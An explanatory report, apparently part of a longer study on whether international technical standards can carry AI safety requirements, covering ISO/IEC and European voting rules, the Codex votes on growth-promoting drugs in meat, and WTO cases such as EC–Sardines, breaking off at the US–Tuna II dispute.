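# Whether international technical standards can carry meaningful AI safety requirements

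## How international standards are made and what legal force they have

An international technical standard is a document, written by a committee, that sets out how to make, measure or manage something. Standards specify, for example, the thickness of a bank card, how much pesticide residue may remain on an apple and the steps a company follows to assess its risks. Following a standard is voluntary in principle, but many have legal weight because legislators cite them, buyers insist on them and World Trade Organization (WTO) law directs governments to use them.

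Five organisations write the standards that matter most for the safety of traded goods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most subjects, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic equipment. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies run together, writes food standards. In Europe, CEN covers general subjects and CENELEC covers electrical ones, and their names are usually joined as CEN-CENELEC.

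Standards committees now also work on artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act states its safety requirements in general terms, such as that people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, explain that standards are supposed to turn these requirements into steps a company can follow. Much of what the law will require of AI developers therefore depends on what the committees can agree on.

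### Who sits on the committees and who pays

ISO and IEC have one member per country, the national standards body. Under their shared rulebook, ISO/IEC Directives Part 1 (2026), a country joins each committee as either a participating member (P-member) or an observer. Participating members must vote on every formal ballot and contribute to meetings. Observers may see the documents, comment and attend meetings. A participating member that fails to vote and does not answer a reminder within four weeks becomes an observer.

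One level down, working groups of experts draft the standards. National bodies appoint these experts, who act in a personal capacity. An engineer can therefore help write a clause that her own national body later votes against.

Dues from the national bodies fund most of the Geneva offices, while experts' employers generally pay for their travel and working hours. This favours organisations that can spare an engineer for several years, often the companies whose products the standard will cover. These companies also tend to know the products best, so their presence is not a defect in itself, but outsiders can rarely tell how far one interest dominates a given committee. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, partly because so little public data exists on who proposes and drafts standards.

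Codex is an organisation of governments. Any member state of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization or the World Health Organization may join the Codex Alimentarius Commission, as may regional blocs such as the EU. International associations, including industry and consumer groups, can attend and speak as observers but cannot vote. The country that chairs a Codex committee pays its running costs, and each delegation pays for its own travel to meetings. Countries occasionally hand over a committee, as the United States did when it passed the one on processed fruits and vegetables to the Republic of Korea, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual 31st Edition*.

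CEN and CENELEC are organised much like ISO and IEC. Their members are the national bodies of 34 European countries. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) requires a national delegation to a technical committee to present a view that takes account of all the interests affected in its country. As in ISO and IEC, experts in the working groups serve in a personal capacity. Organisations that represent consumers, small firms or environmental interests can obtain observer seats.

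### One draft, from proposal to publication

Suppose Sweden's standards body wants an ISO standard for the brakes of cargo bicycles. It submits a proposal, and the participating members of the relevant committee have 12 weeks to vote on it, though the chair can cut this to eight. The project goes ahead if two thirds of those voting approve and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, promise to provide experts. A working group then writes a working draft.

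When the experts agree among themselves, the text goes out as a *committee draft*. National bodies have at least eight weeks to comment, and the committee has to answer every comment. Most of the argument over content is supposed to happen at this stage. It normally ends without a vote. Instead, the chair judges whether the participating members have reached consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues. Consensus need not be unanimous. The committee's leadership must hear sustained objectors and try in good faith to satisfy them, but ISO/IEC state that such opposition is not a veto. The leadership also has a lot of discretion in deciding whether the objectors are an important enough part of the interests concerned to count as sustained opposition. Objectors can appeal. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote of the participating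 members can settle the question.

Every national body, including those that never joined the committee, then has 12 weeks to vote on the *enquiry draft*. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it can go straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it and sends out a *final draft* for a six-week vote. National bodies can vote yes, vote no or abstain, but nobody can change the technical content at this stage.

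At both votes, a draft passes if two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions do not count. Negative votes count only if they come with technical comments, so a country that opposes a draft for commercial reasons still has to give a technical objection.

The quarter rule is usually the harder of the two to meet. When only participating members vote, a draft in effect needs three quarters of them. If 20 participating members vote on the brake standard, 14 for and 6 against, the draft meets the two-thirds test with 70% in favour but fails because 30% of the votes are negative. If five countries from outside the committee also vote yes, the six negative votes make up 24% of the 25 cast, and the draft passes.

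At their normal length, the voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time spent drafting the standard and responding to comments. The upper limit on a project's length has become firmer. ISO (2026) told its committees in May 2026 that from 5 October it would automatically cancel projects that did not reach the final approval stage within 36 months, though an international standard could get one extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend comparing their test results does not count towards the limit. Once a final draft passes, publication follows within six weeks, and the committee must review a first edition within five years.

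### How Codex and the European bodies vote

Codex members must make every effort to reach consensus on a standard and may vote only when those efforts have failed. Each country then has one vote, and a simple majority of the votes cast decides. The EU can vote on behalf of its member states, with as many votes as it has member states present and entitled to vote. A text with 55% support would become a standard at Codex but fail at ISO, which has a two-thirds rule.

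CEN and CENELEC weight votes by the size of the country. A CEN standard needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members plus 71% of the weighted votes. The weights range from 3 for Malta and Iceland to 29 for countries such as Germany and Türkiye.

When CEN-CENELEC members vote on a standard that the European Commission has requested, their votes are counted twice, once for all members and once for only those in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU countries plus Norway and Iceland. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* attributes this to a 2022 EU regulation on standardisation. If the EEA members approve the standard, it passes. If they reject a text that the full membership supports, the technical board looks for agreement, and if that fails, the EEA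 members decide. The EEA count gives Germany, France and Italy more power to block a standard. Together they hold about 34% of the population of all CEN countries, just short of the roughly 35% needed to block a standard if everyone votes, but 46% of the population in the EEA count.

ISO and IEC members may adopt an international standard nationally, but CEN-CENELEC members must adopt a European one, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standard. They generally may not publish a competing national standard without permission while the European one is being developed, and afterwards they may not add their own requirements to what it covers. A member that meets an urgent safety problem can ask for an amendment, and the organisation should act on the request within four months. These rules bind the standards bodies, but parliaments can still legislate within the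 limits of EU law.

### When a draft stalls

Committees can also publish lesser documents, for which the vote is easier to win. At ISO and IEC the options look like this:

| Document | Can it contain requirements? | Vote needed to publish |
|---|---|---|
| International standard | Yes | Two thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Technical specification | Yes | Two thirds of participating members voting |
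| Publicly available specification | Yes | Simple majority of participating members voting |
| Technical report | No | Simple majority of participating members voting |

A *technical specification* is for subjects still under development, or for drafts that did not win enough support to become standards. A *technical report* contains only information, such as survey results or the reasoning behind a standard, and is not allowed to make recommendations. A *publicly available specification* serves urgent market needs and lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

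A stalled draft can become a technical specification at three points: when the committee cannot settle the technical issues in time, when the enquiry vote fails and when the final vote fails. This is attractive because the alternatives are another round of drafting or cancellation, while a specification at least puts the text into use as the disagreement continues. The quarter rule also does not apply to specifications, so the 14-to-6 vote on bicycle brakes would have been enough to approve one.

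A specification is a weaker document than a full standard. Two specifications with different technical solutions can exist side by side. In Europe, a national body has to make a specification available but can keep a national standard that contradicts it, and the committee must review the specification within three years to see whether agreement on a full standard has become possible.

### Limits, test methods and processes

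Standards vary widely in what they require. A *safety limit* sets how much of a hazard is allowed, such as the maximum amount of lead in toy paint. A *test method standard* specifies how a laboratory should dissolve a flake of the paint and measure its lead content, but not what result is acceptable. A *process standard* requires the toymaker to follow a procedure, such as vetting its paint suppliers and keeping records of the checks, but it does not limit the amount of lead either.

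One document can combine several kinds of requirement. Pouget and Zuhdi describe an EU specification for HIV and coronavirus diagnostic tests that sets out how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, which figures to record and what thresholds the product must exceed. A manufacturer can therefore tell whether its product passes. They contrast this with general risk management standards such as ISO 31000, which require a company to document the consequences of its risks and decide which risks it will accept, but give little guidance on how to decide. Two companies could follow such a standard faithfully and accept very different levels of risk.

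Process standards can be specific. IEC 61508, on the safety of electronic control systems, sorts systems into four levels according to the risk if they fail and prescribes measures for each level. A company still has to judge the risk, but that judgment then determines much of what the standard requires.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Some standards spread without outside pressure. Railways with different gauges cannot share trains, so operators have their own reasons to agree on one. But Roberts and Ziosi point out that companies typically need an outside incentive to comply with safety standards, because the harm often falls on someone other than the company that pays for the precaution. There are six main incentives.

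The most direct way for a standard to gain legal force is **citation in law**. A building regulation can require wiring to comply with a numbered standard, which makes that standard compulsory for electricians. Governments like this because it spares them writing the technical detail. Business likes it too. The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) urges legislators to refer to existing standards, though it accepts that standards cannot extend a regulation or replace the role of government.

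EU product law gives standards a milder legal force, through a **presumption of conformity**. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a *harmonised standard* in support of a law and cites the result in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then assume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply another way, but must then show that its own solution meets those requirements. Inspectors must be able to tell whether a company has followed the standard, so CEN and CENELEC look for requirements that are "objectively verifiable". An ISO standard creates no such presumption in the EU unless it is adopted through this European process.

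In **certification**, an outside auditor checks a company against a standard and issues a certificate the company can show customers. How much this matters depends on whether customers ask for it. Roberts and Ziosi note that in some industries a few dominant buyers demand certificates, which changes how their suppliers behave. They expect less of this in AI, where companies in many sectors buy the same models and no small group of buyers has that kind of power.

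Procurement works similarly. A hospital or ministry writes a standard into its tender, and a supplier that does not meet it cannot win the contract. Private contracts can also require a standard.

Standards can affect **liability** after something has gone wrong. When a court decides whether a manufacturer took reasonable care, it often looks at the recognised standards of the trade. A manufacturer that ignored one will find its case harder to defend, although following it is rarely a complete defence.

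The last route, **trade law**, puts pressure on governments. Under the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), a government should base its product regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The companion agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (SPS Agreement) names Codex as its reference for food. A WTO committee has set out six principles for judging whether a standard is international, including transparency, openness and consensus. ISO and IEC standards therefore owe their standing in trade law partly to the procedures used to make them. How much weight the standards carry in a dispute depends on how WTO judges interpret the exceptions.

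### What makes a safety requirement meaningful

A requirement can be called meaningful if it would stop or change a product that is now sold, an outsider can check whether it is met, and someone imposes a consequence for failing it.

A lead limit set above the level found in any toy on the market fails on the first question because it makes no existing toy safer, though it might keep worse toys out later. The voting rules also matter most on this question, because a limit that does force changes gives some manufacturers a reason to resist. An ISO or IEC draft fails if they persuade national bodies with just over a quarter of the votes to vote against it.

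How well compliance can be checked depends on how the committee has written the requirement. An independent laboratory can measure the lead in a toy's paint and compare the result with a numerical limit. It cannot do much to check whether risks are "acceptable" if the toymaker decides what that means. An auditor can confirm that the toymaker has a procedure and follows it, which has some value, but the audit does not certify the toy itself.

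The consequence of not complying may come from the state, as a recall or a ban on sale, or from a certifier, a customer or a court. It has to be likely and serious enough that a company would rather comply. A standard with a strict lead limit and a reliable test would pass the first two questions, but it would fail the third if no law cited it and no shop asked for it.

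## Growth-promoting drugs in meat: Codex limits adopted by vote

A residue limit caps how much of a drug or pesticide may remain in food. Codex has adopted hundreds of these limits, nearly always by consensus. The exceptions have been limits for drugs that farmers give to healthy animals to make them grow faster or leaner. From 1995 to 2023, the United States and other meat exporters pushed for Codex limits for these drugs, while the EU, which had banned their use, opposed them.

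Draft standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission pass through eight steps. The Commission adopts a draft provisionally at Step 5 and adopts the final text at Step 8. A draft without consensus can remain at Step 8 for years.

### The hormone vote of 1995

North American farmers use hormones to fatten cattle on less feed. A British minister told Parliament that the European Community's ban on this practice had been in force since 1988 and also covered imported meat (Hansard, 1995). She added that Codex limits did not bind member countries.

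In July 1995 the Commission considered final limits for five hormones. Three of them (oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone) occur naturally in cattle and people. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), the independent scientists who advise Codex, saw no need for a numerical limit for these. For the synthetic hormones zeranol and trenbolone acetate, the draft allowed 2 micrograms per kilogram in muscle and 10 in liver.

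Spain, speaking for the EU, moved to adjourn the debate until after a scientific conference later that year. The motion failed by 31 votes to 28, with 5 abstentions, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the session. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, a majority agreed, and the limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. That was 53% of the votes cast, too few to pass an ISO standard. The European Community's observer protested that a secret ballot contradicted Codex's promises of transparency, and warned that the Community might rethink its participation. Several member states, including Spain, promptly distanced themselves from the warning.

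The two sides also disagreed about what Codex may consider. At the same session, over the EU's opposition, the Commission adopted four statements of principle on the role of science. The statements base Codex standards on scientific evidence but allow Codex to consider "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health and fair trade. Under the fourth statement, a country that agrees on the level of health protection but objects on other grounds may decline to accept a standard, without necessarily preventing Codex from adopting it. A government that opposes growth promoters for ethical reasons is therefore free to ban them at home but has a weak claim to block a limit for everyone else. The EU had proposed deleting the fourth statement.

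### What "based on" a Codex standard means

The United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban at the WTO in 1996. The case, EC–Hormones, covered the five hormones and a sixth, melengestrol acetate, for which Codex had no limit.

Under the SPS Agreement, a government's measure can *conform to* an international standard, in which case WTO law presumes that the measure is lawful. The measure can also be *based on* the standard without matching it. Or the government can aim for more protection than the standard offers, if it has a scientific justification.

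The panel that first heard the case took "based on" to mean "conform to". On that reading, the EU failed the requirement by refusing meat that met the Codex limits. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this reading, which would have turned Codex recommendations into binding law, in January 1998. It held that a measure can be based on a standard if it builds on the standard or draws support from it, and that a government may adopt some elements and leave out others. It also held that a country does not have to defend its departure from a standard until the complaining country has made a credible case against it.

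The EU still had to justify a complete ban, which went well beyond the Codex limits. According to an EU statement reproduced by the University of Reading, the panel had found three violations: the ban did not rest on a risk assessment, the EU treated similar risks inconsistently, and it had ignored the Codex standards. The Appellate Body upheld only the finding on risk assessment.

The EU had submitted general studies showing that the hormones can cause cancer, but these did not examine the risk at issue, which was from residues in the meat of cattle treated to promote growth. The studies that did examine residues found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly. The EU also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones, for instance by giving too much. The Appellate Body accepted that a government may consider misuse, but the EU had not assessed how likely or how harmful it was.

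The 1995 vote mattered less in court than either side had expected. The EU also lost on melengestrol acetate, which had no Codex limit, because it had presented almost no evidence on that hormone.

### Why the ban survived

A WTO ruling cannot repeal a law. If a government does not comply, the WTO can authorise the winning side to retaliate by raising duties on the losing side's goods. The United States asked for retaliation worth US$202 million a year. WTO's *European Communities* (1999) allowed it US$116.8 million and allowed Canada C$11.3 million. Both countries imposed duties of 100% on selected European products, and the EU tolerated them.

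It also tried to repair its case. In April 1999 an EU scientific committee issued a new opinion on hormone residues in beef. The European Commission (2000) used this opinion to propose a revised law that would ban oestradiol permanently and the other five hormones provisionally, until better data arrived. This fitted the SPS Agreement more closely, because the agreement allows provisional measures where the evidence is insufficient, provided the government seeks more evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The new directive followed in 2003.

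A year later the EU brought its own case, arguing that the United States should have lifted its duties. The EU said it had removed the measures that broke WTO rules, according to *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute*, from the US trade representative's office. In 2008 the Appellate Body could not decide whether the new directive complied, and the authorisation to retaliate stayed in force. The two governments reached a deal in 2009, under which the EU opened a quota for beef from cattle raised without hormones and the United States wound down its duties.

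The ban was still in place when the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (January 2017) described a limited trade in beef certified as hormone-free. American ranchers who wanted to sell to Europe had to follow the European rule, even though their ordinary beef met the Codex limits.

### How JECFA derives a residue limit

The other long dispute was over ractopamine, a drug that farmers mix into pig and cattle feed in the last weeks before slaughter to produce leaner meat. It acts on the same receptors as adrenaline and can speed up the heart.

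JECFA first estimates the *acceptable daily intake* (ADI), the amount of a drug a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. For ractopamine it relied on an experiment in which six men took increasing doses while researchers monitored their hearts. The highest dose that had no effect was 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. FAO (2010) explains that the committee divided this by 50, combining a factor of 10 for differences between people with a factor of 5 to protect sensitive individuals and make up for the small number of volunteers. JECFA rounded the result down from 1.34 to 1 microgram per kilogram, so someone who weighs 60 kg can take in up to 60 micrograms a day.

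JECFA derives its limits from the residues that remain in the animal when farmers use the drug as directed, and only then checks those limits against the ADI. It does not set them by dividing those 60 micrograms among the foods people eat.

The monograph that FAO published on JECFA's 2004 evaluation has the figures. Pigs received the highest recommended dose, and researchers measured the residues 12 hours after the last feed. In kidney the average was 27.6 micrograms per kilogram with a standard deviation of 22.1. JECFA multiplied the average by 0.89, to convert from the salt in the feed to the drug itself, and added three standard deviations:

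0.89 × 27.6 + 3 × 22.1 ≈ 91

It recommended a limit of 90. The same calculation for liver gives 35, and JECFA recommended 40. Muscle and fat contained so little of the drug that the committee instead doubled the lowest concentration ordinary laboratories could reliably measure (5 micrograms) to get 10.

For the safety check, JECFA assumed that a person eats half a kilogram of meat, fat and offal every day, all of it exactly at the limit. Because the body of the animal turns part of the drug into other substances, it also multiplied the figures for liver and kidney to cover the total residue:

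| Food | Limit (micrograms per kg) | Amount eaten per day | Multiplier for total residue | Daily intake (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 10 | 300 g | 1 | 3.0 |
| Liver | 40 | 100 g | 5 | 20.0 |
| Kidney | 90 | 50 g | 6 | 27.0 |
| Fat | 10 | 50 g | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 50.5 |

The total is 84% of the 60 micrograms allowed, so the limits passed this check. Using typical residues instead of the maximum, JECFA estimated in 2006 that people would take in about 9 micrograms a day.

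A limit set this way catches overdosing but has little effect on farmers who follow the label, because nearly every correctly treated pig will pass. The Codex limit for muscle is stricter than the American ones, which Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* puts at 30 micrograms for beef and 50 for pork, but it is still above the highest average that JECFA found in muscle, 5.4. Exporters stood to gain from the limits through access to markets that refused their meat.

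### Four years at Step 8

JECFA recommended the ractopamine limits in 2004 and confirmed them in 2006. The specialist Codex committee on veterinary drugs forwarded them in 2007, and by 2008 they were stuck at Step 8. In 2010 the chair of the Commission set up an informal group of 11 members, including the United States, the EU and China, to look for a compromise. The group met several times but did not find one.

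At the 2011 session the United States called for a vote on adopting the limits. Delegations could not agree whether they had exhausted the search for consensus, as Codex rules require, so the Commission first voted on whether to hold one. *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012) reports 59 votes in favour, 68 against and 9 abstentions. Some of those who voted no were willing to accept the limits but thought forcing them through would damage Codex.

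Ghana asked for a vote in July 2012, and the EU requested a secret ballot, although its observer had complained about secrecy in 1995. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), the Commission agreed to the secret ballot by 92 to 41, decided to proceed by 68 to 64, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67. Seven members abstained, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012). If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have tied and the limits would have failed. The Commission adopted JECFA's values of 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney.

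### Was the science settled?

The exporters argued that JECFA had examined the drug three times and found the limits safe each time. Two American officials said in a statement published by USTR (2011) that "political considerations should not cloud the decisions" of a food safety authority. Many countries cannot afford their own risk assessments and use Codex limits instead, so blocking the limits left them without guidance. The exporters also pointed out that no government would have to let its own farmers use ractopamine.

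Their opponents disputed the data. The EU relied on *Opinion on safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009), a review of JECFA's work by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA concluded that the human heart study could not support an ADI and that the weaknesses in the data would undermine any residue limit. This was a serious objection, since the calculation starts from that study. But JECFA had already applied an extra factor of 5 to allow for the small sample, and its secretariat replied that EFSA had reviewed only the published evaluation, not the raw data.

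China objected that JECFA's calculation left out lungs and other organs that many Chinese people eat. Three Chinese laboratories ran new tests on different breeds of pig. In the Wuhan study, residues were higher in lung than in liver or kidney and remained detectable in lung for nine days. After 12 hours, the kidneys contained between 178 and 374 micrograms of ractopamine per kilogram, far above the proposed limit of 90. These figures are not directly comparable with the limit, because the Chinese laboratories included ractopamine that the pig's body had bound to other molecules, while JECFA's limits count only the free drug.

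JECFA reviewed the Chinese data in 2010 and kept its limits. According to the report reproduced by the University of Reading (2011), its secretary told the 2011 session that, based on the new figures, consumption was about half the ADI, and that people generally eat lung instead of other meat, not in addition to it. JECFA did accept part of China's point, acknowledging that lung might need its own limit if people in China ate a lot of it, as the American Institute in Taiwan (2012) noted in a rebuttal of the EU's position.

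The remaining disagreement had little to do with toxicology. The EU, China and their allies argued that Codex should consider what consumers want, and many of them did not allow drugs used only to promote growth. They also doubted that a standard could be credible without the EU and China, which together produced about 70% of the world's pork. The Council of the European Union's draft conclusions, *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), cited both scientific uncertainty and ethical concerns about animal health and welfare. American regulators had received reports of pigs trembling, breaking limbs and becoming unable to walk after eating ractopamine, though they said the reports did not prove the drug was the cause.

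### What the ractopamine limits changed

The EU kept its ban. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), issued after the vote, named China, Russia, India, Turkey, Iran and Egypt among the countries that also intended to keep refusing the drug. The Council draft called for exporting countries to run a separate ractopamine-free production chain for meat bound for Europe, and for EU inspectors to prioritize auditing it. Taiwan, by contrast, announced six weeks after the vote that it planned to allow residues in imported beef.

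Alemanno and Capodieci expected the limits to lead to another endless transatlantic trade dispute, and thought the WTO would probably rule against countries with bans. The SPS Agreement treats a Codex standard that passed by two votes the same as one that passed unanimously. But after EC–Hormones, a country would not lose simply because its rule was stricter than Codex's. The parties would argue over the science, and the EU was better prepared for that than in 1996 because it now had an opinion on the specific drug from its own food safety authority, EFSA. However, EFSA had mostly found gaps in the data, which support a provisional ban better than a permanent one.

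### rBST and zilpaterol

Recombinant bovine somatotropin (rBST) is a genetically engineered hormone that farmers inject into dairy cows to increase milk production. Its limits reached Step 8 in 1995, at the same session as those for the beef hormones. This time the EU's motion to adjourn succeeded, by 33 votes to 31 with 6 abstentions, and the limits stayed at Step 8. By 2012 opponents were citing animal health, animal welfare and the possibility that rBST contributes to antibiotic resistance. The United States replied that these subjects lay outside Codex's mandate and that no food safety question remained. The Commission asked JECFA for an updated review. Three years later the limits were back on the agenda in Geneva, according to Tips (2015), a campaigner against the drug.

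The dispute over zilpaterol, a drug for beef cattle that works much like ractopamine, shows more clearly what the EU's objections rested on. In 2012 the EU opposed even asking JECFA to evaluate the drug, arguing that the work would be wasted because the EU would block consensus anyway. The Codex Commission went ahead on the advice of FAO's lawyer. JECFA found no safety problem with the limits it recommended, and this time EFSA agreed, according to USDA (2021). The limits still stalled. The American complaint that non-scientific objections were blocking standards was therefore largely right about zilpaterol, though the EU had never hidden its view that such objections should count.

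In November 2022 the Commission voted to move the zilpaterol limits to Step 5. Supporters then tried to skip straight to final adoption. The chair had explained in a letter to members beforehand (Wearne 2022) that skipping ahead would need two thirds of the votes, while adoption itself needed only a simple majority. Agri-Pulse reported that supporters got 84 of the 87 votes they needed.

A year later the United Kingdom, with support from China and others, proposed a compromise footnote saying that countries should trade in zilpaterol-treated meat only by mutual agreement. According to Leprêtre (2024), some delegates thought the footnote would create second-class standards, and others thought it unnecessary because trade always requires agreement. The Commission then adopted the limits without it, by 88 votes to 49 with 11 abstentions. The limits are 0.5 micrograms per kilogram in muscle,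 3.3 in kidney and 3.5 in liver.

The EU announced that it would not accept the meat, and China called the vote a "failure of Codex", according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023). But some developing countries that do not permit zilpaterol on their farms had wanted the limits because they needed a number to test imported meat against. A Codex limit could make a practical difference for these countries if they wrote it into national law.

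### How unusual the votes were

According to an American feed industry association quoted by Petfood Industry, the ractopamine vote was only the third in Codex's 49 years. The same session adopted over 270 pesticide limits and more than 150 food additive provisions. In 2023, the year of the zilpaterol vote, the Commission adopted 498 new texts, according to FAO (2023). Of these, 490 were numerical limits, including three for zilpaterol.

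The proportions were similar in 1995. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Part I. Standards And Related Texts Adopted at Step 8* has 56 entries for that session, and the hormones are part of one. The others include frozen squid, couscous and the sardine standard that was later at the centre of a WTO case, EC–Sardines. The session's report mentions a majority decision on only one of these other entries, after a dispute over whether to give a seaweed thickener an additive number, which it received.

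A country that dislikes a text but does not want to block consensus can have a *reservation* entered in the report. For example, when the Commission adopted a standard for fresh dates in 2025, the EU, Norway and Switzerland recorded reservations because the standard allowed 1% of the dates in the top quality class to be decayed (Leprêtre, 2025). Reservations work well for dates because a country that loses the argument has little at stake.

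The number of votes also understates how often growth promoters divided the Commission. By 2012, the rBST limits had waited at Step 8 for 17 years without a vote on adoption. After losing the ractopamine vote, EU governments considered proposals that would have made such delays more common, including stopping work early on drafts with no prospect of consensus and requiring a large majority for adoption by vote. The limits for hormones, ractopamine and zilpaterol would all have failed under a two-thirds rule.

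## Sardines, tuna and AI rules: when WTO law gives a voluntary standard weight

The hormone cases were decided under the SPS Agreement, which points governments to Codex. Most other product rules, including those for plug sockets and the labels on tinned fish, fall under the TBT Agreement, which does not name any standards bodies. When one government accuses another of ignoring an international standard under the TBT Agreement, WTO judges must first decide whether the document is an international standard. They worked out most of their answer in two disputes, one about sardines and one about tuna.

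### What Articles 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 require

The TBT Agreement calls a product rule that companies must obey a *technical regulation*.

Under the general test in Article 2.2, a regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking into account the risks of not fulfilling it. The listed objectives are national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of human health and safety, animal and plant life, and the environment. Governments may also pursue objectives that are not listed.

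Under Article 2.4, if a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, a government must use it, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for its regulation. This doesn't apply if the standard would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of fulfilling the government's objective, for instance because of the country's climate or "fundamental technological problems". Azevedo (2024) says in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* that WTO judges have yet to interpret "fundamental technological problems".

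Under Article 2.5, governments gain a legal advantage by following international standards closely. If a regulation is in accordance with an international standard and pursues one of the objectives listed in Article 2.2, WTO judges presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, though the complaining country can try to prove otherwise. The same article obliges governments to explain their regulations when another member asks.

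Suppose ISO finishes its standard for cargo bicycle brakes, and the standard allows a loaded bicycle seven metres to stop. A country that writes seven metres into its safety law benefits from the presumption. If it requires five metres instead, it loses that benefit, and an exporting country could accuse it of failing to use the standard (Article 2.4) and of restricting trade more than necessary (Article 2.2).

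The presumption is narrow. Australia invoked it to defend its plain packaging rules for tobacco, relying on guidelines adopted under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. The panel held that a government claiming the presumption must prove that it meets the conditions, and that being "in accordance with" a standard requires a closer match than using it as a basis. It rejected Australia's claim on the more basic ground that the guidelines were not a standard, partly because they did not set out product requirements "for common and repeated use".

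### EC–Sardines

A 1989 European regulation allowed companies to sell preserved fish as "sardines" only if it came from *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru exported a Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex standard, first adopted in 1978, covers both species and 19 others. It reserves the plain name "sardines" for the European species but lets sellers call the others "X sardines", where X is a country, an area, a species or its common name. Codex therefore allowed the label "Peruvian sardines", which the EU regulation prohibited.

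Peru took the EU to the WTO in 2001 and won. The EU appealed, and in September 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the result while changing part of the reasoning.

The EU argued that its regulation was older than the TBT Agreement, which took effect in 1995, and that Article 2.4 did not require governments to revisit existing rules. The Appellate Body rejected this argument because the regulation was still in force. This suggests that a country could use a new standard to challenge an older law, although in this case the standard came before the regulation.

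The EU also argued that a standard counts only if the international body adopted it by consensus. The Appellate Body concluded that the TBT Agreement does not require consensus, though standards bodies remain free to require it in their own rules. It noted that the negotiators took most of their vocabulary from an ISO/IEC guide that defines a standard as a document "established by consensus", but left those words out of their own definition. They also added a note stating that the agreement covers documents "not based on consensus". The ruling on consensus did not affect the outcome of the sardines case, because the panel had seen no proof that Codex adopted the standard without consensus, and the report of the 1978 session did not mention a vote.

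The next question was whether the EU had used the standard as a basis for its regulation. The EU said it had, since the regulation reserved the name "sardines" for the same species as Codex did. It argued that a "rational relationship" between the two texts was enough. The Appellate Body required a much closer connection. At a minimum, a regulation cannot contradict the standard it is supposedly based on, and a government has to take account of all the relevant parts. The EU had adopted the part of the naming rule that suited it and banned what the rest allowed. The EU replied that its regulation did not concern other species, which the Appellate Body compared to claiming that a minimum driving age of 16 has nothing to do with people under 16.

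The EU did win on the burden of proof. The panel had required it to show that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate. The Appellate Body reversed this, following its own reasoning in EC–Hormones. It held that the complaining country must prove that the other government did not use the standard, and that the standard would have been both effective and appropriate for that government's objectives. A standard is effective if it can achieve the objectives, and appropriate if it is suitable for the purpose. Peru objected that a complainant cannot easily know what another government is trying to achieve. The Appellate Body replied that a complainant can ask under Article 2.5, and can learn more during the proceedings.

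Peru met this burden anyway. The EU's stated objectives were market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition, and all three depended on whether European shoppers understood "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*. The panel found that the evidence did not establish this for most EU countries, so labels such as "Peruvian sardines" would inform shoppers well enough. In 2003 the EU changed its rules to let other species be sold as "sardines" if the label also gave their scientific name.

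The country with the five-metre brake rule would be in a stronger position than the EU was. Its rule probably contradicts the ISO standard, because it bans bicycles that the standard allows. But the exporting country would have to prove that a seven-metre limit achieves the regulator's objective, and it does not if the objective is to prevent collisions at five metres. *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee* (Locks, 2023), a presentation by a lawyer at the WTO Secretariat, says that WTO members may pursue legitimate objectives "at levels they consider appropriate". The sardine case depended on a factual claim about shoppers that did not hold up, not on a choice about how much safety to demand.

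### US–Tuna II

In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna often swim below dolphins, and some crews catch the tuna by chasing the dolphins and surrounding them with a net. The United States did not allow tuna caught this way to carry a "dolphin-safe" label. Mexico's fleet used the method under the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), which Crowley and Howse, in *Tuna–Dolphin II*, describe as a regional intergovernmental regime. The AIDCP's own dolphin-safe label permitted the method if observers saw no dolphin killed or seriously injured. Mexico argued that this was an international standard and that the United States should have used it.

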